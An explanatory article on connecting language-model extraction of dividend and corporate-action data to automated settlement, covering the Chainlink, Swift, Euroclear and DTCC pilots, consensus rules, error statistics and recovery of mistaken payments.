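# Letting language model outputs trigger financial settlement without human review

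## How a data record becomes a payment

Settlement is the step in a financial transaction when cash or securities change hands and an obligation ends. Computer programs carry out most of it by reading a structured record (a set of named fields such as amount, currency and date) and moving money accordingly. For decades, clerks and data vendors have produced many of these records by reading company notices and contracts and typing in the details. Large language models can now do that reading, and financial firms and blockchain projects have begun to connect the models' output to payment systems. Without human review, nobody checks the record against its source before the money moves.

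Much of this work concerns corporate actions, which are events such as dividends, splits and mergers in which an issuer changes what holders of its securities own or receive. Issuers announce them in many formats, and data vendors can interpret the same announcement differently, according to *Can AI really understand corporate actions?*, a July 2026 feature in the trade publication Asset Servicing Times. Operations staff then have to decide which interpretation is correct. A plain cash dividend is the easiest event to follow from end to end because holders have no choices to make.

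### From the announcement to the holder's account

Suppose a company with 200 million shares declares a dividend of €0.45 a share. Its notice gives the amount and three dates. *T+1* (2026), a guide from AMI-SeCo, the euro area central banks' advisory group on securities markets, defines these dates. The share trades without the right to the dividend from the ex-date onwards. The settled positions in the books at the close of business on the record date determine who receives the dividend. The money is due on the payment date.

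Those books usually belong to a central securities depository, which keeps the master electronic accounts for a security. Banks and brokers hold accounts at the depository. Custodians, which are banks that look after securities for clients, may hold accounts there or with another bank, and the investor is at the end of the chain. Information about the dividend travels down this chain, and the money follows it. The Corporate Actions Joint Working Group's *Market Standards for Corporate Actions Processing* (2012) says that the issuer should inform its depository, in a formatted electronic form, as soon as it has announced the dividend publicly and at least two business days before the ex-date. European associations of issuers, banks, exchanges and depositories endorsed these standards.

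DTC, the main US depository, receives announcements electronically and on paper from issuers, exchanges, paying agents, trustees and data vendors (*Distributions Service Guide*, 2025). Someone has to extract data fields from the prose and tables in these announcements, and a language model enters the chain at this step. The need for it may be temporary, because a model has nothing to extract if issuers fill in the fields themselves. ECSDA (2026), the association of European depositories, reports that AMI-SeCo now wants issuers to supply event data in machine-readable form, so that firms further down the chain have less to repair.

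Software then validates the record by checking that the required fields are present, that the currency and the security's identifier exist, and that the dates are in a possible order. Because these checks do not compare the record with the notice, a plausible wrong number passes.

The depository then sends the record on as a message in ISO 20022, an international standard that gives each item of data a fixed place and meaning, so the receiving software can use it without a person interpreting it. AMI-SeCo's *Corporate Actions* (2025), the European rulebook for these events, requires the notification (message seev.031) to contain everything the recipient needs to calculate the proceeds. The depository multiplies the dividend rate by each account's position on the record date, and each custodian does the same for its own clients. A preliminary advice (seev.035) gives the expected amounts. On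 the payment date, preferably the business day after the record date, the issuer pays through the depository, the depository credits its account holders, and a confirmation (seev.036) follows.

In the last step, reconciliation, the recipient compares the confirmed amount with the advised amount. This will reveal a payment that differs from the record, but it cannot show whether the record matches the notice, because both amounts come from the record.

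The industry calls it straight-through processing when a transaction goes through all of these steps without manual work. This is one of the stated aims of the European rulebook, but firms do not always want it. In *Why the industry's automation problem is really a data problem*, a June 2026 interview in Asset Servicing Times, Michael Wood of Broadridge said that event volumes were growing by nearly 25% a year and that firms were putting people back into automated flows because they did not trust the incoming data. Broadridge sells software for this work and so has an interest in saying this, but his account fits the design of the chain, in which very little after extraction would reveal a bad record.

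### When a record becomes authoritative

A record becomes authoritative when later systems take their values from it and stop checking it against the source. This can happen out of habit or because a rule requires it. The European rulebook forbids custodians and other depositories further down the chain from changing the "golden source information" that the issuer's depository provides. The rule is sensible because custodians who each made their own corrections would leave holders of the same share with different versions of the same dividend. But it also means a custodian who spots a mistake has to get it corrected at the top of the chain.

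In the United States, when holders have a choice, DTC's guide instructs its participants, the banks and brokers with accounts there, to elect from the option fields DTC supplies, even if the issuer's own document presents the options differently. Yet DTC also warns in the guide that it does not independently verify the information it passes on, and that participants should obtain and check it themselves. The duty to check is therefore spread across all participants, and each can easily assume that another has done it.

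A golden record is the single version of a set of data that all participants agree to treat as authoritative. The ValueExchange's *The golden record dilemma*, a chapter of an industry survey, found that 36% of firms favoured making depositories responsible for it, while 16% favoured issuers and 15% favoured transfer agents, who keep issuers' registers of holders. The chapter lists an end to data interpretation, manual input and multiple reconciliations among the benefits of a golden record. Those reconciliations cost money, but they also expose errors, such as when two vendors report different ex-dates. The ValueExchange acknowledges that one wrong ex-date in a golden record would spread to custodians, brokers and investors, and that the industry has not settled who would pay for the losses. Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchains, has already combined golden records with language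 models in pilots with the payment-messaging network Swift and the depository group Euroclear.

A payment can follow the data record even when everyone involved knows the record is wrong. Guidance from HKEX, the Hong Kong exchange operator, covers a company that buys back its own shares but does not withdraw them from the clearing system in time. The shares are still on the system's books on the record date, so the company has to pay the dividend on them even though it has already cancelled them. It can then claim the money back from the broker or custodian that held them.

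### One dividend, two errors

A dividend of €0.45 per share on 200 million shares costs €90 million. If a model misplaces the decimal point and extracts €4.50, correct arithmetic then gives a total of €900 million, and a payment of €45,000 instead of €4,500 to an investor with 10,000 shares.

An error this large is harder to pay out because the money has to come from the issuer. DTC, for example, allocates a dividend only after it receives the funds from the paying agent or issuer. If the agent sends €90 million against a record that shows €900 million due, the amounts do not match and somebody has to find out why. The inflated dividend gets paid only if the payer works from the same bad record, or if the paying system can draw on a balance large enough to cover it.

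No such obstacle stops a wrong date. Under the one-day settlement cycle that the EU plans to adopt on 11 October 2027, the ex-date and the record date fall on the same day. If that day is a Wednesday, an investor who buys on Tuesday is entitled to the dividend. The trade settles on Wednesday, so the depository's books list the buyer as the holder that evening. If the extracted record date is Tuesday, the depository uses Tuesday evening's holdings, which still list the seller. The totals agree because the company still owes €90 million, and the depository receives and pays out that amount. But if Tuesday's trades covered 2 million shares, €900,000 has gone to the sellers instead of the buyers.

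The standard way to correct a dividend that reaches the wrong side of a trade is a market claim, an instruction that moves the money from the party who received it to the party with the contractual right to it. Under AMI-SeCo's rules, the depository or clearing house creates a claim from seller to buyer when the trade took place before the ex-date but had not settled by the record date. If only the record date is wrong, the Tuesday buyer's trade meets both conditions (Tuesday comes before the Wednesday ex-date, and the trade had not settled by Tuesday evening), and the claim sends the dividend to the buyer. If the ex-date is also wrongly recorded as Tuesday, the trade no longer precedes it, so no claim arises and the seller keeps the money.

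Validation has the same limitation. A rule that the two dates must match would stop the record with one wrong date but pass the record with two. Strict date rules would also hold up records that match their announcements, because some real announcements break those rules. AMI-SeCo's *Corporate Events Compliance Report* (2024) noted continuing trouble in several markets with issuers' key dates and the order in which they appear.

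### Oracles and smart contracts

On a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, fewer institutions stand between the record and the payment. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves assets automatically when its conditions are met. It has no direct access to events outside the ledger, so it depends on an oracle, a service that supplies outside information. *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi* (Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2023), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, gives the example of two developers who tie a cryptocurrency payment to the temperature in a certain city on a certain day. The contract transfers the coins according to the temperature the oracle reports. If one developer bribes the oracle to report less than 10°C on a warmer day, the contract still pays that developer, and it would do the same if the oracle reported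 the wrong temperature by mistake.

A dividend contract would work the same way. Somebody deposits the money, an oracle posts the amount and the record date, and the program pays each holder. The oracle's record replaces the depository's golden record, and a language model may have written it. The issuer's funding may also be less of an obstacle to the €4.50 error here. If the contract holds only €90 million, it runs out of money or fails, but a contract that draws on a larger common pool could pay most or all of the wrong amount.

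### Getting the money back

Settlement finality is the point after which a completed transfer cannot be undone without the recipient's consent or a court order. It is the subject of Principle 8 in CPSS-IOSCO's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012), the international standards for payment systems, depositories and clearing houses. Recipients need finality so that they can spend or lend the money without the risk that the sender will take it back. Finality applies to mistaken payments too, so recovering one requires a new transfer in the opposite direction and depends on who has the power to order that transfer.

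The sender of an ordinary bank payment does not have that power. The sender's bank can ask the recipient's bank for the money, but if the recipient doesn't agree, the matter goes to court. The law often gives the sender some claim to money paid by mistake, but pursuing a claim takes time, and the recipient may have spent the money. The sender does have a known counterparty, however. Duley and colleagues point out that in traditional finance, those responsible for a manipulation can usually be identified, and courts can sometimes claw back the funds.

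A depository is in a stronger position because it runs the accounts and its members have accepted its rules. European standards call for reversing the faulty payment in full and then making a correct one. AMI-SeCo's rulebook has a message for the reversal (seev.037) and reason codes for both errors in the example, IPRI for an incorrect price and IRED for an incorrect entitlement date. The depository must warn recipients first so they can have the cash ready. DTC has a similar process, which it calls a charge-back. It gives participants one day's notice if it identifies a wrong rate or record date within 30 days of the payment, and three days' notice after that. It accepts a paying agent's request for a debit only within 90 calendar days.

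When the depository reverses a dividend payment, it debits its own participants, and a broker who has already credited the dividend to clients must recover it from them. The depository can reverse a distribution of shares in the same way, but a holder who has sold the shares no longer has them to give back. AMI-SeCo found that some markets, particularly those in which investors hold their securities directly at the depository, still report legal barriers to any reversal.

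On a blockchain, there may be nobody with the power to debit an account. Duley and colleagues extend their weather example to a contract that pays out every day for a year based on one temperature reading. Even if someone proves on the first day that the reading was false, the payments continue. A programmer can include a pause or let a later reading replace an earlier one, so their claim that data on a blockchain cannot be corrected at all is not true of every design. But the programmer must do this before the contract goes live, and somebody must hold the key, which brings back the trusted party that many such systems were meant to remove. Without such a provision, the payer can recover the money only if the recipient, whose name the payer may not know, is willing to return it.

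### Who has to act before the money moves

Descriptions of automated settlement often run together three arrangements that differ in what happens when nobody does anything.

A model can fill in the fields for a clerk, who compares them with the notice, and no money moves until the clerk approves. If the clerk is away, the dividend is late. The €4.50 reading leads to a payment only if the clerk misses it, so the protection depends on the clerk's attention, and it is weaker if the clerk sees the draft without the notice.

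A model's output can also settle unless someone objects within a set period. The "optimistic" oracles behind some prediction markets work this way. This is safe only if an outsider is watching, knows the right answer and has enough at stake to object. Someone would probably object to a tenfold dividend. The shifted record date might well go unchallenged, because its victims are scattered investors who bought on a single Tuesday, and most of them would lose a small sum and not know it until the payment failed to arrive.

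The payment can also settle as soon as the contract or payment system receives the output and the other conditions hold. There is then no period for objections, so protection against a wrong payment depends entirely on the automatic checks beforehand and the chances of recovering the money afterwards.

A dividend's timetable can make it hard to tell a payment that people had a chance to object to from one that nobody reviewed. Notice goes out days before payment, so even a record that no person has approved is visible for a while. This is an objection period only if someone is assigned to check the record and has the power to stop the payment. DTC's existing practice, which developed without language models, comes fairly close. DTC publishes information it has not verified, makes participants responsible for reporting discrepancies, and pays when the funds arrive.

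Review practices can also differ between firms handling the same record. A clerk at a data vendor may approve a model's draft with some care, and a custodian may then load it into a system that pays without further review. Or the vendor may skip the review because its contract leaves verification to the custodian, while the custodian's software treats the vendor's file as authoritative. The next bank receives a message that looks the same in both cases.

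## The corporate-action pilots of Chainlink, Swift, Euroclear and DTCC

Chainlink ran two pilots, in 2024 and 2025, that put language models at the start of this chain. In the first, the system distributed a record without human review if the models agreed on it. In the second, an institution had to sign each record before the system treated it as final. Both pilots ended with the distribution of a record, and Chainlink describes no dividend payment in either.

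### The case for automating

The sponsors' case begins with duplicated work. If ten custodians each pay someone to read the same notice, nine of those readings are unnecessary if the first was correct. Chainlink's *Transforming Asset Servicing With AI, Oracles, and Blockchains*, an account of the 2024 pilot, cites research by The ValueExchange and the International Securities Services Association, which found that 75% of firms recheck data from custodians and exchanges by hand, and that processing corporate actions costs a regional investor, broker or custodian about $3 million to $5 million a year. It also cites a finding that about 70% of business units worldwide had paid more than $2 million each because of errors, and that bad data was the root cause of 56% of those errors.

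The duplication also takes time. According to Chainlink's report on the 2025 pilot, confirmed data often needs 24 to 48 hours to reach asset managers. Chainlink also cites larger cost figures from DTCC and Citi. DTCC, the parent company of the US depository DTC, puts the worldwide cost at $58 billion a year. Citi, a bank, puts the average cost of a single event at $34 million, spread over more than 110,000 interactions between firms.

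The two figures are inconsistent. Dividing $58 billion by $34 million gives about 1,700 events a year worldwide. But according to DTCC's *Corporate Actions Processing* page, DTCC's service alone covers about 1.4 million active securities, and a large share of those must pay a dividend or interest every year. Either Citi's average covers only some unusually laborious events, or the two estimates count different costs. The argument about duplicated work does not depend on either number, but neither is a reliable basis for estimating what a language model would save. Neither of Chainlink's reports gives a measured saving in time or money from the pilots.

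### How the 2024 prototype worked

In 2024, Chainlink ran a pilot with Swift, Euroclear and six banks and asset managers, including UBS and Franklin Templeton. The pilot covered six European countries and was limited to the first announcement of mandatory corporate actions, which give holders no choice to make.

The process began with a public document, such as a PDF press release. Software converted it to plain text, and a language model identified the type of event. The next step used a prompt written for that type of event to extract its details. The output had to be JSON, a text format with named fields, laid out according to the guidelines of the Securities Market Practice Group, an industry body that sets out how firms should use the standard messages.

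The work ran on an oracle network, a group of computers (nodes) with independent operators. Each node sent the document separately to three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and accepted their answers only if all three matched completely. If two models had read a dividend as €0.45 and the third as €4.50, the node would have reported a discrepancy. Chainlink chose this rule to favour accuracy over "liveness" (a system's ability to keep producing output) and noted that operators could change the rule.

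Next, the nodes compared their results. If they agreed, the network cryptographically signed a report and published it on a blockchain, and Chainlink's messaging software copied the record to the other blockchains in the pilot. Anyone with access to the ledger could verify the signature. If the models disagreed, the network published an entry flagging the event for manual review. Sending a case to a person instead of settling it automatically is called escalation.

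The comparison inside a node catches a model that reads the notice differently from the other two. The comparison among nodes catches a faulty or dishonest operator, and a model that gives different answers to the same question on different runs. But different models can make the same mistake, and every node queried the same three models, so adding nodes would not catch a mistake that all three make.

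### Twenty-one events

The models agreed on every fixed-income event. According to Chainlink, they disagreed on 7.2% of the equity events, and all of the disagreement came from one Vodafone dividend.

The published equity table has ten issuers and 13 events (nine dividends and four share splits). The fixed-income table has eight events from only four bond documents (AstraZeneca, Rolls-Royce, Ferrari and L'Oréal), because Chainlink took both an interest payment and a maturity from each. Of the 21 events, 20 would have gone through without human review. Coverage, the share of cases that a system handles without escalating them, was therefore about 95%.

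The 7.2% figure is a little odd, because one event in 13 is 7.7% and one in 14 is 7.1%. The smallest sample that gives 7.2% is 69 events with five disagreements, but Chainlink names only one disagreement. Most likely, the table omits a fourteenth event and the percentage was rounded incorrectly. The discrepancy matters little, but the decimal place makes the test look larger than it was.

Chainlink attributes the Vodafone disagreement to the source, a 51-page earnings report with tables and images, whereas an ordinary announcement has one page or a few. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models agreed on a bond prospectus and an offering memorandum. Such documents often run to hundreds of pages, though Chainlink does not state whether the models received them whole. Earnings reports also tend to mention several dividends (the interim, the final, and last year's for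 comparison), so a model can copy a figure correctly but for the wrong dividend.

Chainlink also reports that the most common source of mismatches was hallucination, where a model invents details, and that it was concentrated in certain models, which Chainlink does not name. Since the results tables contain only one disagreement, most of these mismatches presumably occurred during development.

The escalation of the Vodafone dividend is the best evidence in the 2024 report that the design works. The models had trouble with a hard document, the network did not publish any of their answers as the agreed one, and the case went to a person. The other 20 events are harder to interpret because Chainlink did not publish a comparison of the models' answers with human-checked ones. It measured whether the models gave the same answer. If all three had misread a record date in the same way, the event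 would have counted as a success.

The sample was also easy, because Chainlink chose large companies from the main British and European share indices and the most common types of event. Some events were old. Michelin's split announcement dates from May 2022, so the training data of models released in 2024 may already have included its details. The issuers' announcements also omitted some fields. Chainlink expected exchanges to supply details such as the ex-date later, so a record on which the models fully agreed could still lack a date that determines who receives the dividend.

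### What a run without errors can establish

Suppose that all 20 agreed records were in fact correct. Even then, 20 correct records would prove very little about the error rate, and a piece of statistics called the rule of three shows how little. If a system gets a proportion *p* of events wrong, and the events are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

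(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The true error rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The approximation is good for large samples but rough for very small ones.

| Events with no errors | Rule of three (3/n) | Exact 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.5% | 31.2% |
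| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

Twenty correct records are thus compatible with an error rate of nearly 14%. But the 20 events came from only 13 documents, and events from the same document are not independent. Counting each document as one result raises the upper limit to about 21%. One disagreement in 13 equity events is compatible, at the same level of confidence, with a long-run disagreement rate of about 32%, which would require a person to review almost a third of the events.

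The models' error rate may well have been much lower than 14%, and current models are better still, but a test of this size cannot distinguish a system that is wrong once in ten records from one that is wrong once in ten thousand. That difference is what matters for automatic settlement. If each of the 1.4 million securities that DTCC covers had one event a year, an error rate of 0.1% would produce 1,400 wrong records annually. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1% would take 3,000 checked events without an error, and showing that it is no higher than 0.01% would take 30,000.

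The events would also need to resemble those the system will process in use. Testing it on three thousand plain dividends from large companies would not show how well it handles a small issuer's merger terms.

### The 2025 version: a looser vote and a signature

For the second pilot, the group grew to 24 institutions, including DTCC. Chainlink again used models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, and added announcements in Spanish and Chinese. The software now began by computing a hash of the document, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The models had to fill in the fields of seev.031, the notification message that European depositories send to intermediaries.

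In 2024, the complete answers of all three models had to match. The 2025 software checked the answers field by field and accepted a value if a supermajority of the models returned it. The thresholds were adjustable, and Chainlink did not publish the ones it used.

In a hypothetical case, three models each process a record with ten fields, and each model gets each field right 99% of the time, with independent errors. All three return a completely correct record only 74% of the time (0.99 to the power of 30). If two correct answers out of three are enough for each field, the system assembles a correct record 99.7% of the time. This rule avoids many human reviews of records in which one model got one field wrong. However, if two models make the same mistake, they outvote the one that is right. Under the 2024 rule, the third model's disagreement would have stopped the record. In 2025, the Vodafone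 dividend could have gone through if two models had agreed on it, whether or not they were right.

The other changes brought institutions into the process. *Contributors*, such as exchanges and issuers' agents, could add fields that the announcement left out, including record dates, deadlines and the security's identifier. The system recorded who made each addition and when. *Attestors*, such as depositories and transfer agents, had the authority to confirm a record. An attestor reviewed the important fields and their sources on a web page, then signed the record digitally, which changed its status on the blockchain from "unconfirmed" to "confirmed".

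Everything after the signature was automatic. Software monitored the blockchain for the change of status, turned the confirmed record into an ISO 20022 message and sent it to financial institutions over the Swift network. It also distributed the record to Hyperledger Besu, Avalanche, ZKsync and DTCC's blockchain platform.

The 2025 design keeps human review but puts one reviewer at the top of the chain in place of many further down, which is a sensible way to reduce duplicated work. An attestor who compares the record with the notice would very probably catch a dividend of €4.50 that should be €0.45. But the attestor's signature releases the record to everyone at once, and it proves who approved the record without proving that the record is right. If the attestor misses an error, the custodians who used to reread the notice may no longer do so.

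A smaller risk arose before the signature, because the system also wrote unconfirmed records to the blockchains, where smart contracts could read them. A contract that didn't check the status field would act on a draft nobody had reviewed.

Chainlink does not specify whether an attestor's signature means that the extracted record matches the company's notice or that the event itself makes sense. Its own illustration of the process shows why this matters. An invented company announces a two-for-one share split with a record date of 1 March 2025, which was a Saturday, and the extracted record repeats the date correctly and moves to "confirmed". The example is a mock-up that nobody at a depository signed, but an attestor matching the record to the notice would pass it, while one judging whether the event makes sense would probably telephone the issuer.

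### Two meanings of "100%"

In the 2025 report, Chainlink states that the models reached consensus in 100% of events, which measures how often they agreed with one another. It also states that attestors and contributors ensured "100% data accuracy" in the records, but this figure describes the records after people had reviewed and completed them.

Neither figure comes with a number of events, so the rule of three can't give an upper limit on the disagreement rate. Chainlink refers only to "numerous different corporate actions" and publishes no tables like those of 2024. Full consensus on 20 events would be compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 14%, while for 300 events the limit would be about 1%.

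The consensus figure is also not comparable with the one from 2024. A supermajority rule can record consensus even when one model's output differs from the rest, so the rise from 20 of 21 events to 100% could reflect better models, a looser rule or simpler events. The 2024 sample included four share splits, but Chainlink later listed splits among the complex events it planned to add in the next phase, which gives some reason to suspect that the 2025 events were simpler. However, Chainlink's own illustration in 2025 was a split.

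On a web page about its work with banks, updated into 2026, Chainlink (2024) later gave a lower figure of "nearly 100%" for agreement among the models in the second pilot, and applied the 100% accuracy figure only to confirmed records. This more careful version implies that the models disagreed at least once.

The accuracy figure has a different weakness. Measuring the accuracy of confirmed records requires comparing them with correct answers from another source. If the attestors' approval is the standard, every confirmed record is accurate by definition. The share of records that attestors corrected or rejected would be more useful, because it would show how often the models were wrong before review. Chainlink has not published that figure. A rate of zero would be encouraging for automation, but it could also mean that attestors approved records without checking them.

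The claim is least convincing on identifiers. Announcements often omit the ISIN, the international code for a security. Chainlink reports that the models were able to "infer and populate" missing ISINs, and that they reached an accurate consensus in all test cases. An ISIN has twelve characters: a two-letter prefix, nine characters for the security, and a check digit calculated from the other eleven. The nine characters can't be worked out from the wording of a dividend notice. If the document omits them, the model has to reproduce them from its training data or get them from another system.

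A model may correctly recall the ISIN of a large company's ordinary shares. It is more likely to fail where the identifier matters most, such as when a company has several classes of shares or has just carried out a reverse split, after which the shares often receive a new ISIN. The old code would pass the usual validation because it would have a valid check digit and match a real security. Several models could return the same old code, since it would have appeared far more often in their training data than the new one. Looking up the ISIN in a securities database, or getting it from a contributor who knows it, avoids this problem. After the first pilot, Chainlink recommended connecting the system to securities reference data. An attestor therefore needs to see whether an ISIN came from the notice, a contributor or a model's memory, and to treat the field as blank if it came from a model's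 memory.

### Who pays for a wrong record

Chainlink left liability outside the scope of the 2024 pilot, including who would bear the loss if an attestor signed a record with the wrong date and a thousand custodians acted on it. It suggested that cryptographic proofs or certificates for the models' output might reduce concerns about liability in future. In 2025, after five workshops with the participants, assigning liability was still listed as work for the next phase.

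Depositories' existing terms suggest why this is difficult. In its distributions guide, DTCC describes the services of its depository, DTC, as "ministerial", meaning that DTC follows set procedures and does not exercise judgement. DTC accepts no risk of loss to its participants on the transactions it processes, and it notes that its fees are usually unrelated to a transaction's value. An institution that earns a small fixed fee has little reason to guarantee the terms of a €90 million dividend.

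An attestor could sign the record but exclude liability in the contract, as DTC now does for its processing. Custodians would then have no right to compensation for errors, and a cautious custodian would keep rereading the notices, which is the work the pilots were meant to remove. Alternatively, the attestor could accept liability and charge for it, but would then want to review each record slowly. The pilots changed who signs the record, but firms still cannot pass responsibility for errors back to the source of the information, which Chainlink itself lists among the industry's problems.

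### What DTCC had launched by late 2026

DTCC has since put a blockchain service into live use for a different purpose, offering tokenized securities. These are digital tokens that represent a holder's rights to a security and that the holder can move on a blockchain. In December 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sent DTC a no-action letter that permits it to offer them for three years. According to DTCC, the letter covers the shares of the 1,000 largest US companies, funds that track major indices, and US Treasury securities.

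On 15 July 2026, more than 30 firms made the first live trades with the tokens. These included loans of securities, pledges of collateral and exchanges of shares for payment (DTCC, 2026). In one, J.P. Morgan posted tokenized Microsoft shares as collateral with the derivatives exchange CME, and Chainlink's software coordinated the transaction.

The full service opened on 28 October (Asset Servicing Times, *DTCC launches tokenisation service*). Global Custodian reported 20 participating firms, including Citi and State Street (*DTCC launches tokenisation service for DTC-custodied securities*), while Jakubowski (2026) reported 19 (*DTCC launches tokenisation service with 19 firms signed up*). By 1 December, large firms were starting to use the service and DTCC was considering adding functionality, according to Basar (2026) in *DTCC Tokenization Service Considers Adding Functionality*.

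DTC's traditional records remain authoritative under the service. According to DTCC's *SEC No-Action Letter & DTC Tokenization Service FAQ*, DTC moves the original security into a pooled account, creates a token for it and delivers the token to a digital wallet the participant has registered. Participants can send tokens to each other's registered wallets at any hour, but DTC does not process payment for those transfers, and tokens have no value in DTC's end-of-day settlement. DTC can also claw back tokens or force their transfer. This makes token errors easier to correct than on most blockchains, but it would not by itself recover cash a holder had already received.

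DTC remains responsible for dividends on tokenized shares. In its December 2025 FAQ, DTCC planned to deliver the proceeds of some events directly to the wallets and to send others through its existing channels. DTCC does not mention any change in where the underlying record comes from, and its published descriptions of the service do not mention language models. Extraction is unnecessary for data sent through AnnounceDirect, an existing channel that DTCC's *Corporate Actions Processing* training page describes as a way for issuers, their agents and others to send event details straight into its systems.

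DTCC's Collateral AppChain, a blockchain platform on which firms will pledge securities to one another around the clock, may provide a closer link to the pilots. The plan is to run it on the same Chainlink software that coordinated the models in 2025. Chainlink expected it to open in 2026, but Global Custodian's *DTCC, Chainlink collaborate on collateral management platform* reported in September that it was due to launch in the first quarter of 2027. Chainlink and DTCC describe it as using prices, valuations and the terms of collateral agreements. They do not mention corporate-action records extracted by models, although the software could carry them.

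The status of the corporate-action system is unclear. Chainlink called the 2025 version "production-grade", but its report listed deployment readiness and integration with more of the firms' existing systems among the priorities for the next phase. DTCC has described a future in which tokens carry their own instructions for dividends. Its guide for users of the tokenization service lists automatic corporate actions, which smart contracts could carry out as an asset moves, as a benefit of the technology.

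It is difficult to tell from public documents whether any live service already settles payments using records extracted by a model. The DTCC launches are not evidence that one does, but a data vendor can use a model to read dividend notices without announcing it and deliver the results in the same file format as before.

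## How often language models misread financial documents

Some data vendors already use language models on corporate actions. S&P Global (2025), for example, introduced a system that extracts the key fields from announcements in many formats. Dirk Löscher of the depository Clearstream told Asset Servicing Times that these notices suit AI because staff still have to interpret free text. He said this also makes them difficult for AI, since the data is complex, specific to each market and inconsistently presented. Chainlink's pilots measured how often models agreed but gave no error rate, so evidence on accuracy has to come from other financial documents.

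### Recent tests

The Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, lends to banks against securities and must check each security's prospectus to decide whether it qualifies as collateral. In *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026) tested whether language models could make this decision using six criteria, including the currency, the coupon and whether the principal is a fixed amount. A security must meet all six to qualify. Two people separately annotated nearly all of the 145 test prospectuses, which gave 285 scored documents. On the eligible ones, the better model, Cohere's Command-R, was right 89% to 98% of the time on each criterion. Its overall eligibility decision was right for 84% of all documents, and about 9% of the securities it accepted were ineligible.

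The test was easier than producing a payment record. Any fixed principal meets the criterion, so a model that reads €10,000 as €100,000 can still give the right answer. The system could also use human annotations of an issuer's standard terms, which usually overrode the model's reading. On the other hand, the two models, Command-R and Llama 3.3, date from 2024, and newer models have replaced both.

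In *We tested 6 LLMs on SEC filing extraction*, the data vendor Financial Datasets tested newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each in two configurations) on 60 company earnings releases. The models had to extract specified performance figures, such as an airline's load factor, and staff checked the values by hand. Between 95.3% and 99.3% of the extracted values were right, but the models found only 73% to 83% of the figures. Accuracy on new documents would probably be lower, because the vendor refined its instructions over ten rounds on these same releases and reported the last round. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced all three models.

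Accuracy also depends on how much the model has to extract at once. *LEDGER* (Moslonka, de Vitry and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 494 annual reports. It counted answers as right if they were within 0.05% of the figures in regulatory filings or financial databases. The best model, Qwen3.6-27B, found 91.4% of the figures when asked for one at a time, but only 77.2% when asked for all 31 at once. About 14% of the figures it returned in the second task were wrong. The models are fairly small, and some apparent errors may be mistakes in the databases.

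*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested larger commercial models on 370 business documents. Values had to match the answer key exactly after dates and spacing were standardised. The F1 score combines the share of returned values that are right with the share of expected values that the system finds. On finance documents, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 scored 96.2% and Anthropic's with Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had to answer in a single call, scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those over 50 pages, mainly because it left out whole rows. Zhang and colleagues work for the company that sells LlamaExtract, the product that ranked first. Their answer key for ordinary documents also relies partly on agreement among extraction systems, so an error that all of them made would count as correct.

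Newer models still make mistakes on long contracts. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.2%, on Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026), a test of understanding long credit agreements. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have levelled off, which may mean that some of the questions models still get wrong have disputable answers.

### From fields to records

A record is fully right only if every field in it is right. If a record has *n* fields, each field is right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole record is right is *p*ⁿ. For 20 fields that are each right 99.5% of the time, this gives

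0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905

So a model that gets only one field in 200 wrong still gets nearly one record in ten wrong.

| Accuracy per field | Records of 10 fields fully right | 20 fields | 40 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 96% |

Getting 99.9% of 20-field records fully right would take about 99.995% accuracy per field, or one error in 20,000 fields. The required accuracy is lower if some fields don't affect the payment. If only six of the 20 determine who receives how much and when, all six would be right in 97% of records at 99.5% accuracy per field.

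At 99.5% field accuracy, a thousand records of 20 fields each contain 100 wrong fields. These errors affect 100 records if each falls in a different record, but only five if they fill every field of the records they affect. The share of fully correct records is therefore between 90% and 99.5%. The errors may not be independent, but if they are, the share is near the bottom of that range.

In two of the published tests, treating errors as independent is a good approximation. When a security met a criterion, Command-R recognised this between 89% and 100% of the time, depending on the criterion. Multiplying the rates for the six criteria gives 80%, and the model accepted 82% of the eligible securities. The other test, *CARLAR Influence* (Choi, Paul and Singh, 2026), is a study from the bank BNY of cheques, which state the amount once in figures and once in words. GPT-4.1 read the figures correctly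 on 85.2% of 243 cheques and the words on 75.3%. If the errors were independent, it would read both correctly on 64.2%, and it actually did so on 64.6%. These rates understate accuracy on ordinary cheques, because the researchers selected cheques whose two amounts differed or had a blank label in the dataset. GPT-4.1 is also an old model.

Errors can cluster by issuer. Financial Datasets found that one model extracted monthly figures instead of quarterly totals from every release by one company. A low average error rate would do little to protect a company's shareholders if the model misread all of that company's dividend notices.

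### What the models get wrong

Lonkar (2026) argues in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that an extracted figure is right only if its unit, period, sign and entity are also right. This standard is sensible because models often copy a number accurately but choose the wrong one. Financial Datasets attributes every outlying error it found to a release that gave two valid values for the same measure. The same difficulty may explain why models disagreed about a Vodafone earnings report in Chainlink's first pilot.

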